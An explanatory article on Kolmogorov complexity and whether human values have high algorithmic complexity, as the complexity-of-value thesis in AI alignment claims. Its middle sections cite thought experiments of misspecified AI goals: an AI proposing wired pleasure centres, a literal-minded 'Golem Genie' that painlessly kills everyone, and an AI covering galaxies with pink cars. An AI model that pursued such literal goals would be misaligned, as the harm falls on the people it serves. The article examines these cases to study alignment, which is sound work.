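# Kolmogorov complexity and the claim that human values are complex

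## What is Kolmogorov complexity?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string with a strong pattern has low complexity because a short program can generate it, while a string with no pattern has a complexity close to its own length. The measure is central to algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that dates from the 1960s. A well-known thesis in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program specifies them. Judging whether this thesis is true, or even well defined, takes some mathematics.

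Three people arrived at Kolmogorov complexity independently. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) gives priority to the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960. Solomonoff wanted a general theory of prediction and used program length as a step towards it. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions in 1963–64 without knowing of Solomonoff's work, and Gregory Chaitin, then an undergraduate in New York, was the third to do so.

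Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object. Claude Shannon's existing theory measures information relative to a probability distribution over possible messages. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, the English version of a 1965 paper), Kolmogorov asked what that could mean for *War and Peace*, since it is far from clear that a probability distribution over "possible novels" makes sense. Kolmogorov's measure, the length of a shortest program that outputs the object, requires no such distribution.

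### Machines, programs and K(x)

The definition requires a fixed model of a computer, usually the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes the machine as having a finite number of internal states and one or more unlimited tapes divided into cells, each holding a symbol. At every step, a fixed table of rules uses the current state and the symbols under the machine's read-write heads to determine the next state, what each head writes, and whether it moves one cell left or right. Turing machines can imitate any known computer.

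Some Turing machines are universal. Given a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, a universal machine produces whatever the other machine would have produced. Everyday programming languages such as Java or Python have the same power if memory is unlimited. A program, in this setting, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a universal machine takes as its input. Fix one universal machine U, the reference machine. Then, for any finite string x,

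K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U, run on p, outputs x and halts.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) roughly describes K(x) as "the compressed size" of x. But a practical compressor, such as zip, has to find a short version quickly, whereas K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however hard that program is to find and however long it runs. Changing the reference machine can change K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x (the invariance theorem).

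The string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long. The Python instruction print("01"*1000000) produces it in 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits a character, and a shorter program may well exist. Ten million repetitions would take only one more character, because the program grows with the number of digits in the count, while the output grows with the count itself. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the more extreme case of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones, which can be encoded in about 55 bits once sender and receiver have agreed on how to decode them.

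Suppose someone flips a fair coin a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The result is half as long as the first string, but almost certainly no program that generates it is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. Its complexity is therefore about a million bits.

A string can look random and still have a low K. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips at a glance, but a short program computes them. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) note in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the complexity of the first n digits grows only with the logarithm of n. K is highest for pure noise, so it differs from complexity in the everyday sense. Most people would call a novel more complex than a record of coin flips of the same length, but the novel has a lower K because grammar, spelling and plot make its letters partly predictable.

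The usual definition allows only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. This lets a machine tell where one program ends and the next begins when they are joined end to end.

### Complexity given something else

Suppose a program can read a string y for free. The fewest bits that such a program needs to produce x is the conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y). Shen gives the example of sending x to a friend, where the message can be shorter if the friend already has a string y that resembles x.

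Suppose y is the record of a million coin flips and x is the same record with every 0 and 1 swapped. Then K(x) is about a million bits, while K(x|y) is the length of an instruction to swap the digits, perhaps a few dozen bits. If x and y came from unrelated runs of flips, K(x|y) would almost certainly still be about a million bits.

Kolmogorov described experiments at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts would continue, using what they knew of the language, style and subject. Their accuracy gave an upper bound on the text's conditional complexity given that knowledge, estimated at between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character. A reader without that knowledge needs about five bits to identify each letter of the Russian alphabet.

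Free information can save only so much. A program for y, followed by a program that turns y into x, is itself a program for x once a short piece of code joins the two. So

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + a fixed overhead.

Rearranged, this means that being given y shortens the description of x by at most K(y) bits, plus the overhead. So only a complex y can shorten it by a lot.

### Why most strings have no short program

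We can prove the claim about coin flips just by counting how many n-bit strings have a program at least c bits shorter than the string itself, that is, a program of at most n − c bits.

Programs are strings of 0s and 1s. There is one string of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on. The number of possible programs of length at most n − c is therefore no more than

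1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c) = 2^(n−c+1) − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−c+1) programs of at most n − c bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c+1) strings have complexity n − c or less. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the share of them that can be compressed by c bits or more is below 1/2^(c−1).

For example, let n be 20 and c be 11. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, but at most 1,023 programs of 9 bits or fewer. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by 11 bits or more, whatever the programming language. Shen uses the same reasoning to refute an imaginary software company's promise to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. For 1,000-bit files, that would mean saving 100 bits each time, which is possible for fewer than one file in 2^99.

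With c = 21, the chance that the record of the million coin flips has a program of 999,979 bits or fewer is less than one in a million. Gács gives an upper limit of n + 2 log₂ n plus a constant. A program that meets this limit consists of the string itself, an instruction to print it, and some extra bits that mark where the string ends. For a million bits, the logarithmic term is about 40. The complexity of the record is therefore almost certainly within a few dozen bits of a million, apart from the constant.

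The only fact the proof uses about the reference machine is that a program has at most one output, so the bound holds on every reference machine without an added constant. It also holds when only self-delimiting programs are allowed, because that restriction can only reduce the number of programs. The bound describes proportions of strings and does not identify any individual string as incompressible. No general procedure exists for calculating K of a given string.

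### From strings to functions

Most things that people might call a person's values are closer to functions than to strings, because they are like rules that take in a situation and return a verdict. Kolmogorov complexity also applies to functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, meaning that it returns f(x) when given x. If the outputs of f are real numbers with endless decimals, Grünwald and Vitányi require only that the program return f(x) to whatever precision the user requests. A string is the special case of a function that has a single input and returns that string.

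The program must compute f for every input, but it doesn't have to contain a list of the outputs. Consider the function that squares a whole number. At 40 bits per entry, a table of the squares of the first million numbers takes 40 million bits, and a table for all whole numbers is infinite. The program only has to multiply the input by itself, so K(f) is tiny and doesn't depend on how many entries the table has.

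Most functions are not simple. Suppose we describe each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it involves a promise or whether anyone gets hurt. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible situations, so a rule that approves or disapproves of each one amounts to a table of 1,048,576 bits. Each table is a string, so the counting bound applies. All but one in a million of these rules need a program of about a million bits, allowing for a small overhead to convert a program that answers questions into one that prints the full table. The rule "disapprove exactly when someone gets hurt" needs perhaps a few dozen bits.

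Rules with short programs are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible rules, but they include nearly every rule that anyone has ever stated in a sentence. People's actual rules are not random draws from all possible rules, so we can't tell from that fraction alone whether a particular rule has a short program.

Some functions have no program that computes them. Such functions must have infinitely many inputs, because a program can contain any finite table. We can define such a function by listing all programs in order of length, as program 1, program 2 and so on, and letting f(n) be 1 if program n outputs 0 on input n, and 0 otherwise. If program 57, for example, outputs 0 on input 57, then f(57) is 1. If it outputs anything else, or never halts, then f(57) is 0. Either way, program 57 does not compute f. The same argument applies to every other program on the list, so no program computes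 f.

A function like this has no finite complexity. Kolmogorov's definition sets a string's complexity to infinity when no program in a restricted programming method produces the string, and the same convention works for functions. Any finite portion of f is still a finite table with a finite K.

### Four kinds of function

Applying K to what a person wants requires first specifying a function. The four usual candidates are a utility function, a reward function, a preference ordering, and a policy. Utility and reward functions return numbers. A preference ordering counts as a function because it takes two outcomes and returns the one that ranks higher, or reports a tie. A policy takes a situation and returns an action. A commuter deciding how to get to work can illustrate all four.

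- A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The commuter's might give 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to arriving dry but late, and 1 to arriving soaked.
- A preference ordering ranks outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, without attaching numbers to them. The commuter's puts dry and on time first, dry but late second and soaked last, and it might also rank a certain late arrival above a coin toss between the best outcome and the worst.
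- A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The commuter's could be to take the bus if it is raining and to walk otherwise.
- A reward function scores states and the actions an agent takes in them, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it plays the part of a utility function. The commuter's might subtract one point for each minute at the bus stop and five for each minute on foot in the rain.

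## What does the claim that human values are complex say, and what supports it?

The claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity is called the complexity-of-value thesis. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in essays from the 2000s onward, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. *Complexity of value*, a page on LessWrong's old wiki, states the thesis in those terms and adds that a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. The thesis concerns terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The desire to survive, for example, explains many human actions, but people want other things too. The page allows that perhaps only some human values matter morally and that those form a simpler set.

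Other statements of the idea are about AI design more than program length. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that people can build a superintelligent AI that turns out well, but not with any simple design, and recommends that the AI learn human values in detail. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) concludes that human values are "complex and difficult to specify".

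How hard something is to specify doesn't always match how complex it is. Someone who saw only the digits of π might never find the short program that generates them. A long record of coin flips is almost certainly complex, but anyone who has it can specify it by copying it out. Some of Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence concerns only how hard values are to specify. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred that face. People who misreport their own reasons will struggle to write down their values, but those values could still be simple.

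### The Arbital version

The most careful statement is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a 2016 article on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky contributed to. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, that an AI of any intelligence can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. That alone does not make a good AI hard to build, because if the right goal took barely more code than "make diamonds", a programmer could simply write it in. The complexity-of-value thesis is that no one can do this.

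The article limits its claim to "non-meta" solutions. In the comments, its author explains that a meta solution is anything that adds a level of indirection, such as an AI that learns values from labelled examples or models people's minds to work out what they want. We can call this an indirect specification, because it specifies values by referring to people. A direct specification states what is valued without telling the machine to study anyone.

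Let V be human values, written as a utility function, and let H be a detailed record of human beings and what they do. The thesis is that K(V), the length of the shortest program that outputs V, is large. An indirect specification is a program that computes V when given H. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity K(V|H), which could be small even if K(V) is enormous, because H would supply the rest of the information. So someone can accept the thesis and still hope that a short learning rule can compute V from H.

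Arbital also gives a condition for the thesis to be true. Under workable and acceptable methods of AI development, there must be no reliably knowable way to write the AI's direct goals with low algorithmic complexity and have the AI achieve enough of the possible value. The word "acceptable" partly serves to exclude a small program that finds human values by re-running evolution. An earlier draft in the page's revision history on LessWrong also required a definition of value that people would find persuasive, but the later text requires only a reasonable one.

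This condition differs from the bare claim "K(V) is high", and neither implies the other. The condition concerns every goal that would be good enough, and Arbital mentions thresholds of 90% and even 20% of the potential value. If K(V) were a million bits but a crude 500-bit goal secured 90% of the value, K(V) would be high and Arbital's thesis would be false. If V itself had a 500-bit program but nobody could ever know that it was the right one, K(V) would be low and Arbital's thesis would still be true, because no simple goal would be reliably knowable.

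It is also unclear how many bits count as "high". Arbital says that a page of Python code could not hold human values, and elsewhere uses an imaginary specification of 1,000 bytes. A page of 50 lines of 80 characters holds 4,000 bytes, so the imaginary specification would fit on a quarter of the page. These numbers are illustrations, and the article doesn't estimate K(V).

### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

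Arbital lists three propositions that together would imply the thesis. One of them, intrinsic complexity, is that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The article imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and later a human in a simulated world. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains something that the earlier answers left open, so K(new answer | earlier answers) stays above zero and the total keeps growing. The article calls this "a very bad example" and offers it only as an aid to intuition. The dialogue assumes that the questions go on for a long time, which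 is the point in dispute.

Incompressibility is the proposition that attempts to reduce human values to one elegant principle fail. Such attempts include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. In Kolmogorov's sense, this adds nothing to the proposition of intrinsic complexity, because anything with a short program has low complexity however many separate facts it appears to contain. But Arbital also lists under incompressibility the claim that no simple instruction will happen to produce outcomes of high value. This claim covers all the goals one might give an AI, including goals that look nothing like human values.

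Fragility is the claim that a small error in the specification destroys most of the value. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing bytes specified that someone has to be conscious to experience the good life. LessWrong's example is a future with every human value except novelty, in which people replay one optimal experience forever. Its analogy is a phone number, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

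The phone number illustrates fragility well but complexity poorly, because ten digits take only about 33 bits. A photograph can take millions of bits and still show a recognisable face after someone scrambles 5% of the pixels. So fragility needs evidence beyond the evidence for complexity. The thesis depends on fragility, because without it a short approximation might capture most of the value of a very complex V. The examples given for fragility are also chosen for maximum damage, such as leaving out consciousness, which would be a catastrophe. Leaving out fifty bytes about music might lose little value.

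Arbital contrasts value with reasoning about facts, which does seem to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. If value has no comparable core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. A high K(V) only partly supports this worry. It means a learner needs a lot of information, but people regularly learn complicated things, such as languages, from examples.

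One commenter on the article doubted that the degree of complexity matters for policy. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only diamonds, the commenter argued, we would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular definition of "diamond". Another commenter replied that complexity matters for modest tasks. If simple tests could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones, a limited AI that carried out requests would be safe enough, however uncertain people were about humanity's long-term future. But if it is hard even to get an AI to paint cars pink without covering galaxies with pink cars, many more problems remain. The reply seems right, but it depends on whether acceptable behaviour has a simple description, which is a different question from how complex everything people value is.

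### Can one value stand in for the rest?

The usual evidence for the thesis starts with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. Its eighteen entries include pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, just distribution of goods, self-expression, adventure and a good reputation. The list ends with "etc.", and a later version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value* warns that a great many values may be missing from it.

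The list has about 600 characters, or roughly 4,900 bits at eight bits each, and giving every entry a numerical weight would add perhaps 200 more bits. If values are much more complex than this, most of the bits must be in the definitions of the entries and in how the entries interact. Human readers fill in both from their own experience. Arbital similarly argues that many of the entries probably have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones.

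The list of values would be shorter if one of them explained the others. People often say that freedom is good because it makes people happy. Arbital's test for such a reduction is to ask what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about the supposed basic value. An agent with little power might promote freedom to make people slightly happier, but one with enormous power would find better ways, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer need to promote freedom. If we object to that result, we do not value freedom only as a means to happiness.

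Muehlhauser and Helm apply the same test to whole moral theories. They imagine a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that enforces whatever principles it is given, exactly as worded, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. They think rules work no better, because rules conflict, leave cases out, and contain words such as "harm" that themselves need defining.

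Not everyone accepts that the entries are separate. A commenter on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a forum announcement of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, objected that novelty may not need its own entry. The commenter argued that any efficient agent stops repeating itself while it still has options to explore, and that exploring a galaxy would take a very long time. Under Arbital's test, however, an agent that seeks novelty only as a means will stop when further exploration no longer serves its goals. Whether that leaves a dull future depends on how soon it happens. Another comment there quotes the complaint that simple goals are a straw man because nobody proposes them. Yudkowsky's abstract, however, describes proposing a simple design as a common first reaction to the problem.

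The failed reductions are good evidence against theories of value that fit in a sentence, but much weaker evidence against theories that fit on a page. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they cannot test every theory, and they name thirteen families of theory that they leave to the reader. Philosophers have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are almost 2^1001 programs of 1,000 bits or fewer.

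Items that are irreducible to each other can also be compressible as a set. No prime number is a product of other primes, so in that sense none of them reduces to the rest, but a very short program lists them all. Frankena's entries might likewise have a common source that is not on the list.

### The argument from evolution

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay Yudkowsky published in November 2007, considers natural selection, the most obvious candidate for a common source of human values. It favours genes only for how well they spread. The corresponding measure for an organism is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts help to relatives as well as the organism's own offspring. If a single criterion shaped human brains, one might expect humans to want a single thing.

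Yudkowsky argues that to pursue fitness as such, an animal would need to understand what fitness is and which actions promote it, and people acquired that understanding less than two centuries ago. An animal's brain cannot foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can learn to repeat whatever feels good. On his account, natural selection therefore produced brains that reward eating, sex, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances, which correlated with reproduction in the past.

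When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Using planning to pursue existing rewards required a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a new goal, and evolution works through small changes. So people use contraception, eat chocolate and listen to recordings of Bach, whether or not doing so helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky describes this as one pure utility function splintering into "a thousand shards of desire".

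The argument is a good reply to the idea that human values must be simple because one simple process produced them. It also explains why Frankena's list is long. It is less clear that the argument shows K(V) is high. LessWrong's old page concluded that we have no reason to expect terminal values to reduce to any one thing, but that is not itself a reason to expect them to be complex. The page's later version introduces the evolutionary account more cautiously, with "One hypothesis is".

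Commenters on *Rationality Reading Group*, a 2016 online discussion of Yudkowsky's essays, argued about this step. One was confident that no really simple model could be very accurate for something formed by millions of years of arbitrary contingencies, but conceded that complex-looking things sometimes have surprisingly simple explanations. Another thought it more useful to find the error in each simple proposal than to debate in advance whether the answer would be complex.

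Neuroscience offers more direct evidence about the mechanisms that evolved. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain values things through at least two interacting processes, including one based on habit and one based on goals and predicted outcomes. The brain may also add up separate values for many properties of an object, and it usually judges value against a reference point that keeps changing. This machinery is complicated, but complicated machinery can compute a simple function. For example, a pocket calculator contains thousands of transistors, even though a very short program can do addition.

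Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the goal-based process might contain a hidden utility function that is more consistent than people's behaviour. They add that the values people would hold after reflection might be simpler than their present ones, since someone who could choose their preferences might not keep the craving for ice cream. The evolutionary argument is strongest for the drives people have now.

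### The counting argument

Arbital's third argument is a counting argument. The article states that most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. It argues that we should therefore expect in advance that clever attempts to compress human values will fail.

The true figure is far smaller. A thousand bytes are 8,000 bits, and 990 bytes are 7,920 bits, so the saving is 80 bits. There are 2^7921 − 1 programs of at most 7,920 bits and 2^8000 strings of 8,000 bits. The compressible share is therefore below

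2^7921 / 2^8000 = 1/2^79,

or about one in 600 billion trillion. One in 1,024 is 1/2^10, which is roughly the share for a saving of ten bits, so the article may have confused bits with bytes. Its statement remains true, since 1/2^79 is certainly less than 1 in 1,024, but it greatly understates the result.

The larger problem is that the bound treats every string as equally likely, but human values are not random draws, and neither are most strings people deal with. Kolmogorov estimated that a thousand characters of literary Russian contain at most about 1,400 bits of new information for a reader who knows the language, whereas a random string of 1,000 bytes would almost certainly contain close to 8,000 bits. A philosopher's 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, written in English, would very likely compress by much more than ten bytes.

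Saying that the 1,000 bytes are the shortest possible specification also assumes the point in question, which is whether the shortest specification is that long. The bytes are then incompressible by definition, and the counting argument adds no support.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. Suppose a process generates values, and no exact outcome has a probability above 1/2^h. Fewer than 2^(m+1) strings have complexity m or less, so the chance that the process produces one of them is below 2^(m+1)/2^h. With h = 1,000 and m = 900, that is less than one in 2^99. The outcomes need not be equally likely, as long as none is too probable.

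In this form the evolutionary argument could supply the premise that the counting argument lacks. If human history could easily have gone in a vast number of ways, each leading to different values, the values that resulted are almost certainly complex. But h is unknown. It would be small if natural selection leads nearly every intelligent social species to much the same values, and large if the details of human desire are mostly accidents. Accidents in taste would raise h too, so one would still have to decide whether a liking for sugar counts as part of V.

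### From complex values to the goals of AI

LessWrong's page infers from the high Kolmogorov complexity of human values that a random artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is very unlikely to maximise them. This inference relies on an unstated assumption about how AIs get their goals. If someone wrote the goal by flipping a coin for each bit of the program, a particular 8,000-bit program would have a 1 in 2^8000 chance of being produced, and a simple goal would be far more likely. If instead every possible table of verdicts on a fixed set of situations were equally likely, a simple rule would be just as improbable as a complex one, and K(V) would make no difference. Developers instead train AI systems on human writing and on judgements of the systems' behaviour, so the resulting goals depend on data that contain a good deal of information about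 human values. The goals may still come out wrong, but a high K(V) alone cannot show that they will.

More recent arguments for the danger of AI rely less on program length. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. The book's online supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target" and argues that putting some human values into an AI does not make the future partly good. This is close to Arbital's fragility proposition, and a target can be narrow whether its description is long or short. The Kolmogorov wording now appears mainly in reference articles such as the current version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, which uses Arbital's text from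 April 2016.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson reviews the book and takes its core argument to be about prediction. On this reading, even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. This argument does not require human values to be complex. Natural selection has a single criterion, genetic fitness, yet it produced creatures that want other things. If AI training is similar, developers could fail to instil even a goal that a very short program can specify.

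## How much does the answer depend on the reference machine?

People who say that human values are complex rarely name a programming language. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, for instance, counts the 1s and 0s required to specify a Turing machine, but the count depends on how we encode the machine. So a claim that K(V) is a million bits, or just "large", is incomplete without a reference machine. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the number can change from one reference machine to another.

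### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits the movement. Let U be a universal machine and M any other machine, and write K_U and K_M for complexity measured on each. The theorem states that there is a number c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The proof uses the fact that U is universal, which means there is some string i such that U, given i followed by any program p, outputs whatever M would output on p. The string i is an interpreter, like the program that lets a laptop run Python. Now take any x, and let p be the shortest program for x on M, so that p has K_M(x) bits. Then i followed by p is a program for x on U, and its length is K_M(x) plus the length of i. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The constant c is the length of i, which doesn't depend on x because the same interpreter works for every program.

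If M is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, using an interpreter for U that runs on M. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. The two interpreters can have very different lengths.

The theorem says nothing about how large c is. It guarantees only that c is the same for every x.

### A machine on which human values cost one bit

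Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how large c can be. Let s be a record of a million coin flips, whose complexity on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits. A second machine outputs s when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and treats the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal, since it can do everything the ordinary one can with one extra bit of input, and the complexity of s on it is 1 bit.

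We can do the same with human values. Let V be a string that fully specifies them, and suppose for illustration that K_U(V) is 100,000 bits on an ordinary machine U. We define a machine B as follows.

- Given 0, B outputs V.
- Given 1 followed by p, B outputs whatever U outputs on p.
- Given anything else, B never halts.

On B, human values have a complexity of one bit, and every other string costs exactly one bit more than it does on U.

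The 100,000 bits are now inside the machine. Suppose that i is an interpreter that makes U imitate B. Then i followed by 0 makes U output V. That program is one bit longer than i, and U has no program for V shorter than 100,000 bits, so i has at least 99,999 bits. Running B on ordinary hardware therefore requires supplying the whole specification first. By contrast, B needs only the single bit 1 to imitate U.

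We can also easily build a machine W on which the complexity of V is as high as we like. W depends on a number N, say a million. Given 0 followed by p, W runs p as U would, but if the output would be V, it loops forever instead of printing it. Given N ones followed by p, W outputs whatever U outputs on p. W is universal, since N ones make it imitate U, and on W the complexity of V is 1,100,000 bits. The complexity of every other string is again just one bit higher than on U. The large increase is easy to avoid, though, because V with an extra 0 on the end still has a complexity of only about 100,000 bits on W.

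Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a cruder machine that requires m extra bits before every program, so nothing has a complexity of m or less. They call it unnatural, and most people would say the same of B and W. But the definition of K allows all of these machines. Müller writes that in algorithmic information theory "all the universal computers are created equal".

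### Comparisons between goals

Saying only that human values are much more complex than some other goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips, avoids absolute numbers but still leaves the claim dependent on the reference machine. A change of machine can shift the two complexities by different amounts, which changes the gap between them.

Let P be the paperclip goal. Let a be the length of the interpreter that makes M imitate U, and b the length of the one that makes U imitate M. The invariance theorem gives

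K_M(V) ≤ K_U(V) + a and K_M(P) ≥ K_U(P) − b.

Subtracting the second from the first,

K_M(V) − K_M(P) ≤ K_U(V) − K_U(P) + a + b.

Swapping V and P in the same argument shows that the gap can't shrink by more than a + b either. Changing the machine therefore moves the gap by at most the sum of the two interpreter lengths.

Suppose that on U human values take 100,000 bits to specify and the paperclip goal takes 5,000, a gap of 95,000. If a is 5,000 and b is 20,000, the gap on M is between 70,000 and 120,000, so human values are more complex on both machines. But if human values take 20,000 bits on U, the gap there is 15,000, and the gap on M could be anywhere from −10,000 to 40,000, so the paperclip goal might be more complex on M.

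Machine B comes close to the limit. On B, human values take 1 bit to specify and the paperclip goal takes 5,001, so the gap between them goes from 95,000 bits to −5,000. That is a change of 100,000 bits, and the two interpreters together are only slightly longer than that.

These are worst cases. If the shortest program for each goal on M were an interpreter followed by the shortest program from U, both would grow by a and the gap wouldn't change. For the gap to change a lot, one machine has to be especially suited to describing one of the goals.

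### Long strings and single objects

For many purposes the constant doesn't matter. Suppose the complexity of a record of coin flips can differ by up to 5,000 bits between two machines. For a thousand flips, the difference could be five times the length of the record. For a million flips it is at most 0.5% of the length, and for a billion at most 0.0005%. Mathematicians can say, without naming a machine, that the complexity of a random sequence grows by about one bit per flip, because the statement is about what happens as the sequence gets longer.

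Human values are a single object, V, rather than a series of ever longer strings, so V has one complexity on each machine. For any single string, some universal machine has a one-bit program that outputs it. The invariance theorem therefore can't give meaning to the claim that K(V) is high without naming a machine. Müller makes the general point that the constants don't matter much for long enough strings, but that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short ones.

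The choice of machine matters less for prediction. Solomonoff's method bases its starting probabilities on program length, so they also depend on the machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a response to this objection, that the different starting probabilities converge as data accumulate. According to Leike and Hutter, when the method predicts a sequence that some program generates, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. An AI that learned human values from a long stream of evidence might get the same benefit. But the complexity-of-value thesis is about direct specifications, which can't benefit in this way because they have to be complete before any evidence comes in.

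Counting provides a partial defence of the thesis. On any machine, including B, only a tiny share of 100,000-bit strings can have short programs. V has a short program on B because B's designer already had V. If people choose a reference machine before anyone has written V down, and without regard to its possible contents, a low K(V) on that machine would be a real discovery about V, and a high K(V) would not be an accident of the choice. This rule is sensible, but it requires a machine whose design was not influenced by human values.

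### The search for a natural machine

If one machine, or one small family of machines, were the natural choice, we could define K(V) on it. Müller tried to find such a choice by formalizing the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. U needs at least 99,999 bits to imitate B, but B needs only one bit to imitate U.

If a universal machine reads random bits one at a time, its state after each bit defines a machine that handles the rest of the input as the original would. B, for instance, becomes U after reading a 1. For U to become B, the random bits would have to form an entire interpreter, which has a probability of roughly 1/2^100,000. A random walk from machine to machine, restricted to universal ones, should therefore visit U far more often than B. If the long-run share of time spent at each machine converged to the same value wherever the walk began, those shares would be natural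 weights. Averaging over all the machines with these weights would give a complexity that didn't depend on any particular one.

Müller proved that the shares never settle by constructing an endless sequence of universal machines. Machine i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of moving to the next machine is 1/2 at the start, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. These chances multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of never returning to it. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

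The shares do settle for some smaller collections of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the collection resets to a particular universal machine whenever a particular string appears in the input. But someone has to choose the string and the universal machine, and different choices give different weights.

Müller also argues that every other attempt must fail, because there is no privileged way to name things. To measure the complexity of a physical object, we first have to describe it as a string, and any computable way of relabelling the strings is as legitimate as the original. If a collection of machines yields natural weights, the same machines with their outputs relabelled yield weights that are just as natural. The same point applies to values. Suppose a clerk uses knowledge of human values to number every possible situation, giving even numbers to those that people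 approve of and odd numbers to the rest. A program that returns human verdicts then only has to check whether a number is even.

A more practical idea is to pick the smallest universal machine. People have measured the size of a Turing machine by multiplying its number of states by its number of symbols. A 2008 post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines*, shows that this measure depends heavily on which symbols we count. It describes a machine that moves around a quarter of an infinite plane and can detect the two edges but never writes anything. Its distances from the edges work as two counters, and a machine with two counters can be universal. If we count only the symbols a machine may write, this one has none, so its size is zero however many states it has.

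Binary lambda calculus is perhaps the best candidate for a natural small language. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, developed it to obtain concrete upper bounds on program length. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal theory of computation in which everything is a function. Its programs use only three kinds of code: 00 introduces a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 refers to a variable. The program 0010 copies its input to its output.

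*2012/tromp* (IOCCC, 2012), Tromp's entry in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, gives the sizes of several programs. Converted to bits, they are:

| Program | Written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter for binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| The same interpreter | Binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Interpreter for the version that reads whole bytes | Its own language | 344 |
| Interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands | Binary lambda calculus | 893 |
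| List of which numbers are prime | Binary lambda calculus | 167 |

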